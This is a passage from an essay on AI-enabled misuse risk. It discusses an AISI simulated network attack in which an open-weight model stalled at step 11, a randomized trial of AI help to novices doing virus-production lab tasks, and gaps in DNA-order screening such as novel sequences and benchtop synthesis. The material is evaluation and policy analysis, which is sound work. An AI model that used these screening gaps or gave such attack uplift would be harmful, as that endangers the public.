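Cyberattacks can also take many steps. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether the model lacked hacking ability or the ability to follow a long plan. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps completes all of them only about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%. A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore remove most of the protection that a long chain of steps provides. Retrying a failed step in software also takes little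 time, whereas a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and weeks of work. However, the simulated network lacked the defenders that a well-protected company would have to notice the attack and respond.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best direct evidence about skill as a barrier comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a real laboratory between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that could use AI models or one that had to rely on the internet.

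Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models of the time scored well on written biology tests, so the result suggests that answering questions about laboratory work is quite different from helping a beginner do it successfully.

But the trial can't rule out that the models helped. Only nine people completed the core set, so few that the researchers would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

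The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones. Newer models may be better at spotting what a beginner has done wrong. The participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. The trial is good evidence that lack of skill was still a serious barrier in the summer of 2025, but that may have changed.

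### Screening orders for DNA

Materials may be a more lasting barrier than skill, because advice cannot supply them. Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that *screens* its orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Toner cites screening as an example of a useful defence and points to the screening rules in President Biden's now revoked executive order on AI.

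Screening also has a weakest-link problem, because a customer refused by one company can try another. But this gap is easier to repair than a leak of knowledge. Once a careless supplier starts screening, the next attacker can no longer buy there, whereas a published result stays available to every later attacker. Governments can also count the suppliers, and each new group needs a supplier to fill its order.

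Screening works best against dangers that biologists already know about. If a model helped somebody design something new, its sequence might not resemble anything on the list. Checking customers would still help, but it would do little to stop a respectable scientist with bad intentions. Equipment that lets a laboratory make its own DNA would also weaken these checks.

### Where delay buys little

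A delay helps least when there is no known defence against a dangerous result, because researchers may use the extra time to look for one and find nothing. The delay still has some value, since an attack in ten years is better than an attack tomorrow. It also gives governments time to prepare measures such as food reserves and emergency hospitals, which would limit the damage but not prevent the attack.

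Defences can also arrive too late for harm already under way. If someone breaks a cipher, banks can switch to a replacement, but they can't re-encrypt messages that an eavesdropper recorded years ago. A delay protects those messages only if their contents no longer matter by the time someone breaks the cipher.

Sometimes the buffer is much shorter than expected. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The open-weight lag would then give no warning. Very fast progress could also create several dangers at once that require the same experts and money to address.

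Delay also helps little when people can use a result with ordinary means. A new method of fraud may require only a laptop and a telephone, so defenders have no rare materials or specialist equipment to monitor. If a group has a 90% chance of overcoming each of three obstacles (materials, skill and equipment), it will succeed about 73% of the time once the knowledge is public. Banks can still block suspicious payments and refund victims of fraud. There would be no defence against Bostrom's imaginary bomb, made from glass, metal and a battery, and no adequate remedy for the harm, so people's safety would depend almost entirely on the knowledge staying secret.
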